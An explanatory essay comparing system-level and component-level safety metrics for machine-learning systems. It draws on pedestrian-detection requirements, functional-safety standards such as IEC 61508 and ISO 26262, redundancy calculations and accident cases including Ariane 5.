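# Attaching safety metrics to system requirements or to components in machine-learning systems

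## What a safety metric measures and what it can be attached to

A safety metric is a measured quantity offered as evidence about safety, together with the threshold it has to meet. In a system that contains machine learning, the quantity can describe the whole system (how often a car fails to stop for someone on a crossing) or one component (what share of pedestrians the car's detector finds). Engineers who put machine learning into cars, aircraft and industrial controls disagree about which of the two their safety requirements should name. Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise vocabulary, so the terms need to be defined first.

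### From harm to threshold

Safety engineering starts from harm, meaning injury, death or damage. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. If a car keeps going while somebody stands in its path, that is a hazard even if the person jumps clear. Aviation engineers use the term "failure condition", which Pai (2025) treats as a synonym for "hazard" in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

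In the process described in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, devise measures against it, and then write safety requirements. A system requirement states what the whole system must do to keep a hazard acceptably rare in its operational domain, which is the conditions in which the system has to work, such as daylight, dry roads or a given country. The acceptable rate depends on the hazard's severity. In civil aviation, Pai explains, a failure condition that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's workload may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours. Worse effects have stricter limits, and standards in other industries use safety integrity levels to grade how strict a requirement is.

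A system meets its requirements through its components, the parts that engineers can build, test or replace separately. Allocation means dividing a system requirement, or the failure rate it permits, among the components that carry it out, so that each has its own component requirement. A performance requirement specifies a metric and the values it may take. A machine-learning component contains a model, which is the trained function, and the processing before and after it. The component and the model can have very different scores.

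### A pedestrian on a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) follows one requirement most of the way down from the system level. Its example is a hypothetical self-driving car approaching a crossing on a British road, in daylight and changeable weather. The system requirement is that the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This requirement doesn't depend on machine learning and would apply unchanged to a car with hand-written software.

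A stereo camera above the rear-view mirror sends 30 images a second to an object detector, which draws a box around each pedestrian. For this component Gauerhof and colleagues write three performance requirements:

- At 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.
- It shall not miss any of them in more than one frame in five.
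- It shall place each of them within 50 cm of their actual position.

The reasons for these numbers lie mostly outside the detector. The 50 metres is roughly the distance that Gauerhof and colleagues estimate a car at 60 km/h needs to stop comfortably on a damp road, assuming it slows by about 20 km/h each second. (Steady braking at that rate takes three seconds and covers only about 25 metres, so the figure contains either a generous margin or an error.) The one frame in five comes from the limited computing power on board and from the next component, which ignores changes that last a single frame.

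The 50 cm figure has the least support. It rests on an assessment, not backed by any calculation, that an error of this size leaves a sufficient safety margin. It also fits poorly with another assumption in the same example, that only people within one metre of the crossing intend to cross. If someone stands 80 cm away and the detector places them 50 cm too far out, they appear to be 1.3 m away and the car need not stop, even though the detector has met its requirement.

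The requirements on the detector lead to requirements on the data. If a labeller's box cuts off a pedestrian's arm, a detector could pass the 50 cm test when measured against that box but fail it on the street. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore require labels that enclose the whole person and exceed the smallest possible box by no more than 10% in any dimension.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) later reused the 50 cm limit on position error for a different system, an emergency brake for country roads that exists only in a simulator. On the internal test images, the detector had a median position error of 1.0 cm and a largest error of 12.7 cm, well within the limit. But the limit came from a car that plans a comfortable stop in town, while the new system brakes at full force on a rural road. Whether 50 cm is the right limit for the new system depends on the emergency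 brake, and can't be determined by measuring the detector's position error.

### Counting hits and misses

Position error is a distance, but most detector metrics are calculated from counts. Suppose a set of test images shows 100 pedestrians, and the detector draws 120 boxes, 90 of them around a pedestrian. The ten pedestrians without a box are false negatives, or misses. The other 30 boxes, drawn around things like dustbins or shadows, are false positives. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Precision is the share of boxes that contain a pedestrian, here 90 of 120, or 0.75.

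Developers can usually trade precision for recall, or vice versa. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose the minimum score for a box to count. If there are 100 objects to find, lowering that threshold might raise the number found to 97 and the number of boxes to 200. Recall would rise to 0.97 and precision would drop below 0.5.

Which of the two errors matters more depends on the hazards. Borg and colleagues consider the missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for nothing and the driver has no chance to counteract it. In rough terms, misses cause the first hazard and false positives cause the second, but the counts also depend on how well a box must fit. Borg and colleagues require the area shared by the drawn box and the true box to be at least half of the total area the two cover. A badly fitting box on a real pedestrian therefore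 counts as a false positive. Their false positives included children almost 80 metres away, only a few pixels in size, and braking for such a child would be the right thing to do. After spending a good deal of project time getting everyone to understand the counts in the same way, they reserved "false positive" for the model and "ghost braking" for the system.

### Why machine learning makes the choice harder

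Engineers can check a conventional software component against its written specification. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, is based on the assumption that a component's safety requirements are complete. Nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives a partial one, that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule can filter out some false positives, but it is far from a full definition.

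Developers have examples instead. The National Academies treat the training data as the component's real specification, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The labels on these examples are also unstable. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels 81% of the time on average.

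Some errors are also unavoidable with machine learning, because distance, darkness and fog make images ambiguous and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. The National Academies conclude that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for this. The detector therefore cannot meet a requirement of zero misses, and someone has to decide how many misses are acceptable.

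These errors differ from the random failures of hardware. A model that no longer learns in use is deterministic, as Pai stresses, so an image that it misreads today it will misread every time. The chance element lies in which images turn up. Pai accordingly defines the model's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here 1(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs. If the mix of inputs changes, the failure probability can change even though the model stays the same.

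A test score has the same dependence. The model reached a recall of 0.9986 on Borg and colleagues' 139,526 internal test images. Recall was 0.78 on the 778 images that showed a partly hidden pedestrian, and these accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. If half of the pedestrians in the test had been partly hidden, the same model's recall would have been about 0.89.

Gauerhof and colleagues used real video and found a wider spread. Their miss rate, averaged over detector settings that ranged from few false alarms to many, was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall, 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 62% for small figures with more than three quarters of the body hidden. The overall rate was 29%, but this is weak evidence about their own requirement, which concerns British crossings from 50 metres away. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and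 mostly showed people very close to the car. They concluded that the dataset could not support their safety requirements.

### Three kinds of attachment

A metric may be measured on one thing while its threshold belongs to a requirement on another, and a good deal of confusion comes from assuming that the two are always the same.

A metric can be a standing property of a component, such as "This detector finds 99% of pedestrians", which could go on a data sheet. Engineers measure the component, and any threshold applies to it regardless of the vehicle it is installed in. The averaged miss rate above is a common metric of this kind for automotive detectors.

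The same measurement on the same component can also be attached to a requirement that engineers have allocated to that component. Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The allocated requirement allows the machine-learning component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if its model detects the sign in at least six. Assuming that misses in different images are independent, Pai derives a required recall of at least 0.9 per image for the model. This recall is much lower than the 99.98% detection rate required of the component, and it is sufficient only with the vote over 12 images.

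Redundancy can serve a similar purpose in cars. An engineer quoted in the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described running several detection algorithms in parallel to get "reasonable requirements" on each component, since the algorithms are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian.

Finally, engineers can measure the whole system and require it to meet the threshold. Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and recorded whether the car hit the person. The car hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, although emergency braking began at the first possible moment in all 25. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. A collision count depends on the brakes, the speed and the distance as well as the detector.

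One way to tell the three apart is to ask what would change if the manufacturer made the car faster and left the detector alone. A standing property would be unaffected. For an allocated metric, the old measurements would remain valid, but someone would have to recalculate the threshold, since 50 metres might no longer be enough to stop in. For a system metric, the limit on collisions would stay the same, but the tests would need repeating.

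The term "performance requirement" obscures these differences because engineers use it at both levels. Pai applies it to the functions of whole aircraft systems, to machine-learning components and to the models inside them. Borg and colleagues use labels beginning with "SYS" for their six performance requirements, yet five explicitly concern the pedestrian recognition component. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, one practitioner lists performance, safety and traffic comfort among the high-level metrics for the entire driving software, and adds that precise specifications for every function are hard to get. The term is clear only when the level is stated, as in "a performance requirement on the detector" or "a performance requirement on the vehicle".

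There are three views on where safety metrics should go. One is that they belong to system requirements, because only the whole system, in its setting, can be safe or unsafe. Another is that engineers should set thresholds on components and measure them directly, because components are what they can specify, test and improve during development. The intermediate view is that component targets are acceptable only if engineers derive them from a system requirement and show why a component's measured performance satisfies that requirement. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calls this a linking argument. It is part of the assurance case, which is the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

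## The case for attaching metrics to system requirements

People who want safety metrics tied to system requirements start from the claim that safety is a property of the whole system. They draw on accident research, functional-safety standards and recent writing on machine learning.

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that nobody can tell whether a plant is acceptably safe by examining one valve in it, and that talk of the "safety of the valve" is meaningless without knowing where the valve is used. An engineer can state the valve's reliability, the probability that it will behave as specified over a given time and under given conditions, but whether that behaviour is safe depends on the rest of the plant.

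"This detector finds 99% of pedestrians" is a statement about reliability in this sense. Christian Kästner draws the same line in *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine learning. He classes a model's accuracy as reliability, along with its robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the output. Software can't be unsafe by itself, he argues, and neither can a trained model, because harm arises only when something acts on the output. (Others make the same claim about general-purpose AI models.)

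### Accidents in which nothing failed

Leveson's best evidence comes from accidents in which every component met its requirements. One is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which she describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told that such signals would mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines early and the spacecraft crashed.

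Another example is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve. The lander's legs, its software and the reactor's computer would all have passed tests against their own requirements.

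These single cases show that such accidents happen, but not how often. A little numerical evidence comes from a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, summarised by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022). The specification was the primary cause in 44% of the incidents, and design and implementation in another 15%. The sample is small and contains no cars, but it supports Leveson's point, because a component can fully meet a wrong specification.

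Leveson also argues that a system can be safe even if its components are unreliable. In a fail-safe design, for example, when a part breaks, the system moves to a state in which nobody gets hurt. She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank will burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure will be higher and the damage may be worse. In Kästner's retelling, the tank holds flammable gas and the engineers thicken its walls. He suggests they might do better to keep the thinner walls and add a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets dangerous. The installation would then be safer, even though the tank itself would be less reliable.

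The analogy with machine learning is loose in one respect. A stronger tank makes the remaining explosions worse, but a detector with higher recall doesn't make the remaining collisions more violent. Kästner makes a more modest claim about models, which is easier to accept. He argues that a better model errs less often but each error does as much harm as before, and that a team that works only on the model may never build the mechanism that would have caught the error. He therefore advises developers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to design the system around its mistakes.

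### Integrity levels in industrial control and cars

Functional-safety engineers built a similar principle into their standards long before they had to deal with trained models. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants. Engineers who follow it begin with a safety function, an action that prevents a particular hazardous event or limits its consequences. In IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to stop the vessel from rupturing.

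A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be. In the example, the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 covers factors from 10 to 100, SIL 2 covers 100 to 1,000, and so on up to SIL 4. This function therefore needs SIL 2. A vessel that would rupture once in ten years without the function should rupture about once in 1,500 years with it.

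The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from the pressure sensor through the controller to the valve, but manufacturers advertise "SIL 2 sensors". According to an IEC explanation that the equipment maker Omron reprints as *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, the phrase should mean that the sensor can support safety functions up to SIL 2, but is not enough on its own to achieve SIL 2. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) gives the same warning to managers, who may think they only need to buy a certified controller and connect everything to it.

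A device has a systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses confidence that the device is good enough against systematic failures for a function at the SIL of the same number. Systematic failures are those that people build in, for instance through a wrong specification or a software error, while random hardware failures come from wear. The grade applies only under certain conditions. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) gives the example of a temperature sensor with SC 2, whose grade covers measuring temperatures from 0 to 100 °C with a stated accuracy, provided that the user installs, uses and maintains the sensor as the safety manual prescribes.

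Suppose engineers build a safety function from a controller capable of SIL 3, a sensor capable of SIL 2 and a valve capable of SIL 1. Coleman explains in *Avoiding SIL Misconceptions* that the function can claim SIL 1 at most, however low its calculated probability of failure. A better controller would not raise that level. Coleman works for Emerson, which sells valve equipment and so gains when customers worry about their valves, but the rule agrees with Reeve's account.

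Nor do three parts of the right grade guarantee the result. Reeve adds up the probabilities that each part fails when needed:

P(function fails) = P(sensor fails) + P(controller fails) + P(valve fails)

If each part fails with a probability of 0.005, each alone would reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which is within SIL 2. The function as a whole fails with a probability of 0.015, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 67 and only reaches SIL 1.

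This precedent only partly supports the system view. The target belongs to the function, but the sum above requires a figure for each part, and Reeve wants manufacturers to state both failure data and systematic capability. IEC 61508 also fits machine learning awkwardly. According to another IEC text, reprinted as Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, software has no SIL in isolation, and engineers can generally prove that they have met the numerical targets only for random hardware failures. For software, assessors mostly judge the developers' methods. A trained model's repeatable errors are systematic, but the main evidence about them is a measured rate, which has no obvious place in the scheme.

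ISO 26262 defines four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers determine the level when they analyse the hazards of a vehicle function, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. They then write a safety goal, the top-level requirement that addresses the hazard, and give it the same level. The requirements derived from the goal inherit the level, and so do the components that have to fulfil them, according to *ISO 26262 Definitions* by the software company Ansys. *Automated ASIL Allocation and Decomposition according to ISO 26262* (Münzing, OstertagBertsche and Koller, 2018) accordingly treats the level as an attribute of the safety requirements for component functions.

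A pedestrian detector's level therefore depends on how the car uses it. The detector might receive a stricter level in a car that brakes by itself than in one where it only lights a dashboard icon. Engineers can also reduce the level on a component by assigning the same safety requirement redundantly to sufficiently independent components, so the level also depends on the car's other components.

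ISO notes that the part of ISO 26262 on these analyses does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. A detector that misses a pedestrian in the dark is usually not broken. The standard therefore provides a model for passing requirements down from hazards to components, but it does not set an acceptable miss rate.

### The National Academies on machine learning

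In 2025 the National Academies made a similar argument about trained components. Because perception will always contain errors, they argued, the system has to allow for its own uncertainty when it acts. Their example is a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let the system recognise the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is an unfamiliar kind and looks capable of moving, the car should leave it a very large margin.

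Two detectors may miss equally many pedestrians while only one of them reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, which lets the car slow down. Recall does not capture this difference. The National Academies therefore want components to report calibrated uncertainty. If a component predicts with probability 0.99 that a pedestrian will go to one of a set of places next, the pedestrian must go to one of them in 99% of such cases.

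They also point out that cars, hospitals and many other settings are open worlds, in which new kinds of object or disease will turn up after deployment. A component can have a detector for novelty, but engineers can only test it on novelties they already know about. Nobody can check before deployment whether these resemble future ones. The National Academies again propose a system-level remedy, a continuing process in which people identify novelties, collect data on them and retrain the components.

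The National Academies' *A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Learner-centric evaluation assesses the model, usually its accuracy on one task. Application-centric evaluation assesses the integrated system in the environment where people will use it. The report concludes that general performance metrics are usually insufficient for evaluating safety, and that the gap in methods is larger for application-centric evaluation. It calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering.

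These are an expert committee's judgements, and some of them fit poorly with a pure system view. The same agenda describes application-centric evaluation as largely undeveloped, so a manufacturer who accepted the argument today would find few established methods for acting on it. The National Academies also want engineers to test each machine-learning component in each scenario, and to redesign components so that they keep a verified accuracy throughout the operational domain. They would keep component scores but object to relying on them alone.

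### Objections to component-level assessment

The most basic objection to component scores is that they ignore context. As Leveson puts it, a component that is perfectly safe in one system may not be safe in another. The National Academies describe a medical example in which an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital has a higher error rate when a different hospital uses it on a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

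Supporters of component metrics may reply that engineers can write the context into the component requirement, as Gauerhof and colleagues did when they specified a distance of 50 metres and a position close to the crossing. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to list, but a system requirement can omit unforeseen conditions too.

Component scores also tend to average over errors with very different consequences. The National Academies note that learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over all the training data, which is why they do worse on rare cases. Suppose one detector misses 1% of pedestrians in every situation. A second misses 20% of children who step out from between parked cars, but only 0.5% of other pedestrians. If these children make up one encounter in 100, the second detector has the better overall miss rate, about 0.7%, but misses 20 times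 as many of the children.

Developers can fix much of this at the component level. They can set a separate threshold for each scenario, or use training methods that penalise some errors more than others. The National Academies propose public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and specify how severe the harm could be in each, so that developers could train for low risk instead of low average error. But developers have to get these severities from a hazard analysis because a detector's test results can't provide them, so a component metric weighted in this way already depends on the system.

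Testing components one at a time can also miss dangerous interactions between them, and the Mars Polar Lander is the standard example. Many such interactions are possible in a self-driving car. In a typical architecture reproduced by the National Academies, the perception part alone contains eight vision components, and other modules combine their outputs and plan the car's path. Each component could meet its own target while the combination does something nobody intended.

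But testing the whole system may miss the same interactions. The English reactor overheated because an oil alarm coincided with the addition of catalyst, and a test of the complete plant would have exposed the flaw only if somebody had tried that combination. Leveson says thorough testing is no longer possible for modern high-tech systems. She recommends analysing the hazards and constraining how components may behave together. The accidents she describes are therefore a strong argument against relying on component scores, but a weaker one for relying on a system score such as a collision count.

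Another objection is that a company that fixes a detector's recall at the start of a project may settle the architecture before anyone has compared the alternatives. The National Academies don't put it quite this way, but they describe an accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate, and the cost and complexity of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. A lower speed or a second sensor might achieve the same safety for less money. Kästner warns that teams that concentrate on reliability can overlook safety mechanisms outside the model.

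But the people who collect the data need a number to start from. They can't work out how many images to label from "The car shall stop for pedestrians." The National Academies suggest training on a small amount of data first and plotting how accuracy grows as data is added, so that designers can estimate how much more data a given target would take. A provisional target does little damage if the company is willing to revise it, but revising it is harder once a supplier has signed a contract to meet it.

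Finally, scoring a component encourages people to improve the score. Kästner observes that raising accuracy is the core skill of data scientists, and that interest in robustness has crowded out broader thinking about safety in many industry, government and university projects. He suspects that robustness attracts researchers partly because they can state it as a formal property and test models against it. A component can also score well for the wrong reason. The National Academies mention a system that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background, which would work well on any test set where the bears stood in snow.

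Kästner accepts that better accuracy still makes accidents rarer if nothing else changes. A system metric can distort effort in the same way, because a team that has to pass 25 simulated collision scenarios can tune the car to those 25. The objection applies to any fixed test, though it may be worse for component tests, which are further from the harm. How closely component scores track the safety of the system has to be measured.

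### One detector in two vehicles

A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose a detector misses 1% of encounters with pedestrians, where an encounter is the whole approach to a person and not a single image. In one vehicle the detector works alone. Another vehicle has the same detector and a second sensor, which misses 2% of encounters and whose misses are independent of the detector's. This vehicle overlooks a pedestrian only when both miss:

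0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

Out of 10,000 encounters, the first vehicle overlooks 100 pedestrians and the second overlooks two. The detector's data sheet would be identical in both.

If the system requirement allows a vehicle to overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, the vehicle with the lone detector exceeds this limit tenfold and would need a detector that misses no more than 0.1%. In the other vehicle, the detector could miss 5% and the pair would still just comply. A rule that detectors must find 99% of pedestrians is therefore far too lenient for the first vehicle and stricter than necessary for the second.

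The 0.02% figure assumes that the two sensors fail independently, but fog or darkness may affect both at once. If the second sensor still misses 2% of all encounters, but 30% of those that the detector misses, the pair misses 0.3% of encounters. That is 15 times the calculated figure and three times the limit. Separate tests of the two sensors would not reveal the problem, because each sensor's overall miss rate is unchanged. The sensors have to be tested on the same encounters, or analysed together to find what could make them fail at the same time.

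Safety engineers are wary of such multiplications for this reason. Reeve explains that under IEC 61508, combining redundant elements can raise systematic capability by at most one level above that of the weakest element, however many elements there are. Even that gain is allowed only if an analysis of common causes justifies treating the elements as independent. One level corresponds to a tenfold reduction in risk, while the calculation above gave a factor of 50.

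Redundancy can also introduce faults. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems in flight tests came from the extra system that managed the redundancy, not from the control software itself. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents*, the most effective measures remove a hazard or make it much less likely by other means, such as reducing unnecessary complexity.

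The second sensor also affects ghost braking. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for the false alarms of both. Two sensors that each raise a false alarm once in 10,000 kilometres would cause nearly two needless emergency stops over that distance, unless their false alarms coincide. Requiring both sensors to agree would prevent most of these stops, but the car would then miss a pedestrian whenever either sensor did. If the sensors' misses are independent, this change would raise the vehicle's miss rate from 0.02% to almost 3% of encounters, while the detector's own miss rate would stay at 1%.

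## The case for measuring components directly

The comparison of the two vehicles started from the detector's miss rate, which someone has to measure on the detector itself. Engineers who build components add that they need such figures before any vehicle exists, and often for vehicles they will never see. They can accept Leveson's point that safety belongs to the whole system, but they object that they can't work out what to build or how to test it from a system requirement alone.

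### Testing early and finding the fault

A team can test a trained detector on labelled images before anyone has designed the brakes. According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, AI components need extra work at the design, implementation and testing stages because developers build them differently from other software.

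One thorough test of a trained model covers every copy of it. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, contrasts this with human operators, who are too numerous and varied to all be tested in depth. Because they vary, human operators are unlikely to all make the same mistake. An error in a trained model affects every copy at once, which is one more reason to find it early.

Testing components separately narrows down where a fault lies. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, describes a steering lock operated by four software components. One handles the request to lock, one processes the vehicle's speed, one decides whether to lock, and one works the switch. If the steering locks while the car is moving, a test of the whole car reveals the hazard, but the speed processing, the decision or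 the switch could be responsible. For every failure, ZVEI lists two possible causes, a fault in the component itself and invalid input from elsewhere. An engineer can tell them apart by feeding the component correct input. If the speed-processing component still reports zero speed for a moving car, the fault is inside it.

Borg and colleagues' tests produced two simulated collisions. The collisions alone would have made the pedestrian detector seem at fault. Only the recorded braking times showed that a better detector would not have prevented either collision.

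This argument has a limit, because some accidents, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, happen without a faulty component. A team that trusted its component tests might not look for other causes.

### Parts for unknown buyers

A chip maker or software company may sell the same part to many carmakers, and often has to finish it before they have designed their vehicles. ISO 26262 has a procedure for developing such a part, known as a safety element out of context, without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The element can be a microcontroller, software or a whole subsystem.

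In the procedure ZVEI describes, the supplier's engineers write down the safety requirements they assume the missing system would place on the part, and give them an ASIL. They develop and verify the part to that level, and compile a safety case to show that it meets the assumed requirements. They also list the assumptions of use, which are conditions the buyer has to provide, and pass all this on in a safety manual.

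The buyer derives safety requirements from the actual system, compares them with the ones the supplier assumed, and checks every assumption of use. If something doesn't match, the part is unsuitable or the buyer has to add safety measures. The supplier's ASIL holds only if the assumed environment matches the real one. ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook the effort these checks take. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) had already identified difficulties in dividing the safety work among chip makers, system suppliers and carmakers.

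In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues develop, as an example, a conventional software component that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction machine, to a stored position. They then put it into two machines. One assumed requirement is that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of that position. The component can guarantee this if the stored position is correct, its own command is accurate to 0.01 radians, the angle sensor to 0.02 and the arm's hydraulics to 0.01.

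Both machines use the same component, with the same figure of 0.01 radians. The smaller machine often works outside construction sites, on tasks that need precision, so its engineers fit a better angle sensor and protect the stored position with an error-detecting code. The giant machine's hydraulics don't meet the assumption, but it works on closed sites and its tasks need little precision. Šljivo and colleagues therefore don't consider a badly placed arm hazardous there. They drop the requirement from that machine's safety argument and treat it as a matter of quality.

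A pedestrian detector is harder to sell this way. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) suggests only that the procedure might show how to organise the development of a perception subsystem while the rest of the driving function is unknown. It adds that nobody can fully verify such a subsystem without a complete specification. Some assumptions of use are also hard to check. A buyer can easily measure a camera's height, but the detector's recall also depends on the mix of pedestrians it encounters, and a buyer who wants to know whether local streets resemble the supplier's test set has to collect data there.

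### An assumption that nobody checked

The first flight of the European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows what can happen when nobody checks whether an old component suits a new system. The rocket carried an inertial reference system, which measures attitude and movement in space, from its predecessor, Ariane 4. Furniss reported at the time that nobody had tested the system for the new launch environment. This example involved neither ISO 26262 nor machine learning.

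The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) traced the failure to a software design decision. According to findings quoted in C2 Wiki's *Ariane Five*, the designers had not protected against one value, related to horizontal velocity, becoming too large. They had not fully analysed what values it might take after lift-off. This did no harm on Ariane 4 because of the path that rocket followed in its first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 was more powerful and flew a flatter path.

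According to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), both of the rocket's inertial reference systems failed simultaneously, so having two did not help. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Years of successful flights on Ariane 4 were good evidence about the component in that rocket, but not about how it would handle values that only Ariane 5 would produce.

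The software concerned was an alignment function, and the board's first recommendation was to switch it off immediately after lift-off. Buyers of safety elements out of context face a similar problem, since a part made for many customers often contains functions that a particular system doesn't need. ZVEI tells them to make sure that these functions stay inactive. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also recommends a separate qualification review for every item of equipment that contains software and complete simulations of the whole system before any mission, so the board evidently did not regard component reviews and system simulations as alternatives.

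### A failure budget for a learned model

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), two railway and certification engineers, make the most detailed attempt to fit a model's measured errors into a functional-safety standard. They observe that training a model resembles fitting a line to data, but with a far more flexible curve and far more data. They therefore treat a learned model as a statistical model and ask what an assessor would demand of such a model.

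Four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973 show why a good score doesn't establish that a model has the right form or that the data are representative. The usual statistics, including the measure of how well a straight line fits, agree across all four to at least two decimal places. Yet one dataset follows a curve, one contains an outlier, and in another a single extreme point determines the line.

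Braband and Schäbe describe most machine learning as drawing a boundary between classes. A model that puts one training example on the wrong side may do the same to a whole region of similar inputs, so they ask for either 100% correct classification of the training data or a sound calculation of the error probability. Only the calculation seems adequate, because a model that has memorised its training data can classify all of it correctly and still fail on new inputs.

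Does AI then need a safety integrity level of its own? Braband and Schäbe answer that engineers can determine the level exactly as they would for any control system. The hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box and considers only the consequences of its faulty behaviour. A nursing robot that gives medicine needs a level, and so does a self-driving car. An assistance system normally needs none if a human can always override it. (An assistance system that can cause ghost braking doesn't meet that condition.)

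A learned model changes which failures count toward the limit set by a function's safety integrity level. With conventional software, only random hardware failures count. A learned model has a failure probability even when its developers have followed every rule, and Braband and Schäbe count this probability toward the same limit. This gives a measured error rate a place in IEC 61508 that it otherwise lacks. They describe the software's behaviour as random. In a model that no longer learns, however, the randomness comes from the inputs, as Pai pointed out, and from which examples went into the training data.

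Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number X. In each class, X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The classifier answers "left" if X is at most z and "right" otherwise. If the dangerous error is to call a left object "right", its probability is:

α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value, and the subscript L refers to the left class. The classifier's developers have to estimate m_L and σ_L from a sample. To be cautious, Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with the unfavourable bound of its confidence interval. The true value is worse than that bound with probability γ, so the two estimates add 2γ to the error.

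A SIL 1 function may fail at most one time in ten when something calls on it. Braband and Schäbe give half of this budget to the hardware and half to the model:

0.1 = 0.05 (hardware) + 0.05 (model)

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

If the developers knew the bell curve exactly, they would place the boundary z about 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the left class. With a sample of 100 left objects, the same formulas put it at about 2.6 estimated standard deviations, and with a sample of ten, at about 4.8. The further out the boundary lies, the more right objects the classifier calls "left". That error is not the dangerous one, but its counterpart in a car would be ghost braking. Keeping the function equally safe with a small sample therefore makes it less useful.

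For SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, a thousand times stricter. Dividing it in the same proportions gives α = 0.000025, or one left object in 40,000. Few samples contain enough objects that far from the mean to show whether the bell curve still fits there. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it takes the true model as known, and nobody knows the true distribution of street scenes.

They pose a slightly harder problem as a research challenge. An unknown rule divides a set of points in a plane into two classes. Under what assumptions could a safety argument satisfy an accepted standard, and how could anyone check those assumptions? They conclude that if nobody can solve even this problem, at least some kinds of AI algorithm are unusable for safety functions. Until someone solves it, they would either give the AI no critical function or have a simpler conventional system with the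 necessary SIL check its decisions and block the dangerous ones.

### What the integrity level belongs to

In this scheme the level belongs to the control system that carries out the safety function, and the model receives a share of the permitted failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the machine-learning component, but only after engineers have defined the architecture. They base the level on how severely the component's failures would affect the system, and the level determines how rigorous the development has to be. Neither proposal treats the level as a property that stays with a model when it is used in a different product.

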